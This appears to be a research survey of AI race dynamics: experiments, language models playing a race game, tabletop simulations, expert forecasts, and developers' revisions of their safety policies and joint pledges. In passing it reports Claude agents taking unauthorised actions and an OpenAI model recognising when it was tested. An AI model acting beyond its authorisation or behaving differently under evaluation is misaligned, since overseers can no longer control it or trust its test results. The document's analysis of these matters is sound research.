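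Older experiments give some support to the idea that competitors who are behind act recklessly. Fernández Domingos and Han recount that people in laboratory tournaments often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low, when a gamble could improve their rank, or when the winner took most of the reward. But the results vary with the rules of the contest and with who is playing. Few of these studies involve a race in which each risky move both speeds a player up and adds to a cumulative danger. The nearest precedent is a patent-race experiment that the economist Daniel Zizzo published in 2002.

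### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment's largest gap is that it had no comparison group playing without a rival. Every participant raced against someone under the same competitive rules, and only the maximum risk varied. The experiment can therefore show what participants responded to while competing, but not whether competition made them less careful.

The rule that spares losers also gives players who expect to lose a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe, since they can take the higher points without any danger. An AI company in third place has no such protection, because its model could still cause a disaster and bring lawsuits or new regulation.

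A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt outsiders. It isn't clear how this difference would affect behaviour. Some players might take more care with other people's lives than with their own winnings, while others might take less because someone else would suffer the harm.

The players also decided alone, within two minutes. In a company, the decision to release a model involves engineers, safety staff, lawyers and directors, any of whom may object, and investors, who may push for release. The game had no regulators or customers, and players could not talk to each other or make promises. The stakes were small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, players received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work, and the total bonus could not exceed £5.

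Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that governments could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments. They may be right, but their own game was already highly transparent. Players saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, close observation helps firms to stop, but a disaster in that model ruins both firms. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a rival's recklessness threatened only the rival, so seeing it mainly gave players a reason to keep up.

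### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same two-player race with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Human players chose it 56% of the time.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it didn't play like a person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also differed from one another much more than separate runs of the same model did. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk in a way people hadn't, choosing Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

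The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the game. In one set of races, the prompt included a sentence about the lead executive's attitude to risk. Changing this sentence from the most cautious description to the boldest raised a model's rate of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. A model that looks careful in one version of the race may therefore look reckless in another with the same payoffs.

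It isn't certain that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test with a Qwen model, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game affected the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. Larger models may well understand the race better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

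They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. Adding competitors did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe moves. For GPT-5-nano, the rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while for GPT-5.4-nano it stayed between 84% and 87%. Because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, these results can't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, a question on which theorists disagree. For a study of how companies behave, the language-model races are mostly useful as a warning against substituting simulated players for people.

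### Tabletop games

Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but allow richer situations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

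Unlike the volunteers in the online race, these players could negotiate and make promises. The company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. They typically focused on making their systems more capable and turned to safety near the end, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it.

When a team was about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI in the game, the facilitator almost always offered it the choice to wait. No team in the 43 games delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the players knew about the risks. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

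Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In some of these, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. For example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until safety research is complete, but secretly continues. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end of the game often broke down into cyberattacks or military conflict. Agreements had the best prospects when teams recognized the problem early, spent years building trust, and verified compliance strictly.

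In the games, the US government team also often wanted autonomous weapons, and the company teams often objected. Sometimes the companies refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policy, often doing the work in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded this pattern well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. It shows that informed people find such a bargain plausible, but not how often real companies would accept one.

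The game itself probably encourages racing. Its designers built it so that companies would pull ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they set conditions for winning. Because the game ends, a team that gambles on an unsafe system in the last turn loses nothing if the dice go against it, whereas a real company would face the consequences, which could include human extinction. Without a version with different rules for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the players' behavior was due to the game's design.

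The games are also thinly documented. The three facilitators filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also helped to design the exercise, and they ran the sessions, interpreted the players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Their account is most useful as a source of situations to prepare for, since the frequencies it reports are weak evidence about the world outside the game.

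### What experts expect

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, participants see how others answered and why, and can change their own answers. The method reduces the influence of rank and reputation and helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody made new efforts to reduce AI risks, and again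 assuming companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures.

Without new measures, competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-scoring risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical measures, that fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. This suggests that they think racing is dangerous but that the danger can be reduced, although a risk that starts high can also fall further.

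In written comments, one expert on the panel expected market forces to push companies into releasing models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought that developers could reduce racing fairly easily by forming a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would police one another and set minimum standards. That expert was less sure about rivalry between countries.

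In the study behind the 16.6% figure, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy and privacy, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of mass death. Racing is also as much a cause of other dangers as a danger in itself. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, experts could count the same disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

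The figure also does not represent all 272 experts. Only 68 listed competitive dynamics among their areas of expertise, and the study asked people to rate only the risks they knew about. People who specialise in a risk may well be the most worried about it. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few had direct knowledge of how such companies make decisions.

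Expert judgement is weaker evidence than behaviour because it records what people believe will happen. The experts lose nothing if they are wrong, and nobody can check their forecasts until 2030. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record of accuracy do. The rounds of discussion can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, and specialists who have read the same theoretical papers may be repeating their conclusions.

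The different kinds of evidence also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Han co-wrote several of the formal race models, the experiment and the language-model study, and is a listed author of the Delphi study, many of whose authors served on its panel. Saeri led the Delphi study and also ran the sessions in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators pooled their recollections. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. An advantage of the online race is that its participants' behaviour could contradict the researchers' expectations, and it contradicted both preregistered hypotheses.

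## How developers rewrote their own safety policies

Unlike volunteers in an online race, AI companies have earlier promises to keep. The dated versions of their policies show what each company once ruled out and now permits, but not why it made the change.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The original used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to add a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank. It later explained that it had hoped to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

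These rules amounted to a promise that Anthropic would pause if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Even the 2023 version of the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic set a lower bar, adding in a footnote that it might reduce its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. So the policy already depended partly on what rivals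 did, though few people would have learned this from Anthropic's summaries.

Most of the early revisions gave Anthropic more discretion. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between tests and dropped several numerical rules for running them. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason each time, arguing, for example, that specific test methods go out of date and that so few employees could steal a model that they added little to the risk. It also broadened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

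### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's plan is close to the industry recommendation for the more familiar dangers. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

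Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans are much further apart for AI that can automate research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, and not even teams backed by leading states could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs, study its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic could finish all of this work without achieving the result it recommends.

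Much of the new policy relies on publicity. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to develop an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic was moderately confident it would do this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. If Anthropic had missed the goal, the policy would have required only a progress update.

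Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out how dangerous it believes its models are, how it protects against the dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has about 60 pages on the possibility that models might act on harmful goals of their own, and lists weaknesses in the argument.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough to go ahead. They may approve a model partly because other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, an argument that Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis". If Anthropic relies on this argument and the industry as a whole poses a high risk, Anthropic's report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done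 to get governments to act. If the argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

Anthropic must also bring in at least one outside reviewer when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. They can disagree in public, as METR partly did over the August report, but they can't stop a release.

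The California law that makes safety frameworks enforceable may also not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles such legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so departing from the policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

Four smaller revisions followed by July 2026, all of them listed in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They went in both directions:

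| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated AI research and added that it might pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The trust gained the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons moved from models that "significantly help" an expert team to models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists |
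| 3.4 (8 July) | Anthropic narrowed the automated-research threshold, promised to disclose each redaction, and guaranteed the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy appears to be current. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the latest dated entry on the policy page in November was the August risk report.

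### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, which it describes in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Both depend on what competitors are doing, and both concern "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 reserved that term for a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a major cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by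 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

One of the situations in Appendix A is "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It no longer has to delay if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the idea behind this, because the leader in that model can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

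The heading "Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a close race between careful companies. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does. If four rivals are careful and a fifth isn't, Anthropic has no duty under this heading to match the four.

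The appendix also contains a weaker promise, called "General upleveling". If a rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

For a highly capable model, the duty to delay therefore depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals:

| Rivals with a similar model, or close to one | Their safeguards | Must Anthropic delay? |
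| --- | --- | --- |
| None, on clear evidence | Not relevant | Yes, until it can show that it has contained the risk or it loses its lead |
| At least one | Strong at all of them, on strong evidence | Yes, until it matches them |
| At least one | Weak at one or more | No |
| Unclear | Unclear | Only if Anthropic judges that one of the first two rows applies |

The third row may well describe the usual state of the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence that no rival is close would be hard to find. The second row doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. A promise would also be most useful in a close race against a careless rival, because a company with a long lead or careful competitors is under less pressure to cut corners.

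These definitions began to matter in practice on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner reported that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the previous day had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic added in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. Whether it now has to delay anything under Appendix A depends on how it views its rivals, and outsiders can't check that view.

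### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused to finish its safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, then, it dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

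Practical problems were another reason to replace the old policy. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to settle arguments about risk, but found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

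The US government had meanwhile turned to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for the higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

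The race models give some support to the argument against pausing alone, but that argument is much weaker when the company's own AI model would add a new danger. When three companies already sell a model that can help design a pathogen, a fourth adds little danger compared with the first. Appendix A partly reflects this difference, since its strictest duty applies when Anthropic is ahead.

Anthropic also has evidence that restraint can spread. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then almost always took more interest in that practice. However, the practices in these examples are fairly easy to adopt. A rival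 might publish a policy or build a filter to attract staff and still decline to join a long pause.

Other critics object to the withdrawal itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". Some of its staff had encouraged that reliance. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay presenting such policies as a workable way to get developers to stop when they needed to. Someone who believed this might reasonably have taken a job at Anthropic, or worried less about the lack of a law.

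An Anthropic spokesperson defended the change in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, saying the company had warned "from the beginning" that it would need to revise the policy rapidly. Anthropic did give that warning, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a company can reserve the right to change its rules while its staff encourage people to count on them.

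By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes inside Anthropic and wasn't there when it made the original promises, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this but thanks Anthropic for announcing that it would not keep its promises instead of quietly breaking them, which at least let outsiders adjust their expectations. He also thinks the episode makes future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. If he is right, the change has weakened the trust that Appendix A needs, because its conditions work best when rivals believe each other's statements about safety.

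### The Pentagon's deadline

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on the same day that the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum over military use of its Claude models. City AM reported the two events together but did not claim that either caused the other, and Anthropic's explanation of the new policy doesn't mention the Pentagon.

At least part of the new policy predates the ultimatum, since the roadmap goal on weapons filters is dated 19 February. The dispute had also begun before the ultimatum, so the dates don't rule out that it influenced the policy. But the rewrite gave the Pentagon nothing it was demanding. The dispute was about limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves such uses to Anthropic's usage policy.

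### Similar clauses at other companies

In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

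The burden of proof here differs from that in Appendix A. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it finds grounds to lower them, while Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has evidence about its competitors. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's stricter requirements still apply, but Anthropic has no duty to delay.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the industry. It said they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. In a framework published the same month, Meta committed to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Under this wording, the commitment might not cover a model that only matched what other companies already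 offered, however dangerous it was.

A reader can't predict from these clauses alone what a company will do when it has to decide. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests on its Astra model, which had proved extremely good at hacking. The outside testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway.

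### The dropped bans on military use

Companies have also loosened their rules about who may use their models and for what. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had removed the phrase. OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy for clarity, and it kept a ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. It also said some national security work fitted its mission, citing a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Under the new wording, an army could use the model for paperwork or to find flaws in its software, but not to design a missile.

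Google's change in February 2025 went further by removing the whole list of applications that the company had promised not to pursue. Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight and adherence to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revision by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later, but mostly about rival companies rather than rival countries. Both companies concluded that their own restraint would mainly help less careful rivals.

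Both companies dropped their bans well before January 2026, when the Pentagon ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts, so that order can't have been the cause. They may have been hoping for defence work, but neither gave that as its reason.

### The training delay of November 2026

Developers sometimes hold back when no rival does and no published rule obviously requires it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, notes that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. Both companies were responding to problems that had already occurred.

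The delay Amodei announced on 30 November had no such trigger. He said Anthropic had put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says he wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). He also said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. The essay announcing the delay describes such steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

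Anthropic took other steps that autumn without waiting for competitors. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable, though safety and security work can start at once. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress across the industry, and Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies haven't delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

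Announcing a delay does not prove that the company slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. Anthropic decides when the safety work is finished, and it released new models on 9 November, when the delay was already planned. The post also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. In its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk that one in an essay would not.

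The financial cost is also hard to judge. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. That suggests investors weren't alarmed, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and can feed into the larger run when it starts.

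Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close behind. His claim is about a company's position in the race, so it is compatible with the forecast, which is about when the danger arrives. A company could give up a good part of its lead and delay the danger by less than a week. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Anthropic's February argument about the limits of acting alone.

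Lifland and Amodei draw different conclusions from those limits. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

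## Joint pledges to governments and how far they were kept

Developers can also make the same pledge together, which should avoid the main objection to acting alone. But in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model, joint pledges worked because someone could punish the companies that broke them. Since 2023, developers have made at least four prominent joint pledges to governments, and none carries a penalty for breaking it.

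### What the companies signed

The White House commitments came first. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it
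- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

The companies agreed to start immediately, but the White House set no deadlines and assigned nobody to check compliance. The first version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best.

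Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, signatories promised to publish a safety framework, define which risks they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded those limits. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because each company would set its own limits and judge its own models, it could keep the promise by setting limits too high to restrict what it developed or deployed.

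On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump described as corporate "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says its main elements include internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside evaluation. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

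The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists all the signatories: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States or China, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

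Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository, which could make companies much easier to compare. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

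Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text, but he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before."

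| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, then 16 | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, with later additions | February 2025 for frameworks | Each company, against its own limits |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | None announced | Independent experts, under a framework still to be agreed |

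It is too early to judge compliance with the two newest pledges.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on the 2023 pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In it, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, each taken word for word from the original document. They gave a company a point for each criterion if they could find something it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it complied. They did not count press reports, leaks or other outside analysis.

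Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the pledge. For example, it is hard to decide what counts as "advancing privacy".

| Company | Criteria met, out of 30 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
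| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The sixteen companies' average score was about 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Each company could earn one point on each of three criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each, so the other two companies that scored above zero must have had one point each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

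Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to describe their security to potential thieves. They also hadn't promised to publish how they were keeping their commitments, apart from the one on public reporting. The next-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to explain, because a company that runs a reward scheme has good reason to advertise it to attract reports.

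Some scores are probably too high. The best result, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies didn't make models that produce either, and many got the points automatically. A company that received all four of those points automatically and scored 11 out of 30 overall would have met only 7 of the other 26 criteria, or 27%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material.

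The results are also nearly two years old. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models to the institute's successor before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

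At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, which suggests that most signatories published one. But the twelve include companies such as Nvidia that weren't among the original sixteen, so the count isn't a compliance rate.

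xAI published only a draft in February 2025. It promised a finished version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August. Two other original signatories were much later. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

None of these delays led to a formal penalty. A company could also meet the deadline and later weaken what it had published, as several did when they rewrote their policies on pausing.

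### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition of the institute's index relies on expert judgement rather than a checklist. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

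Anthropic came first. On the index's scale, an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F nothing, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. Anthropic's results were:

| Area | Grade | Points for that grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
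| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

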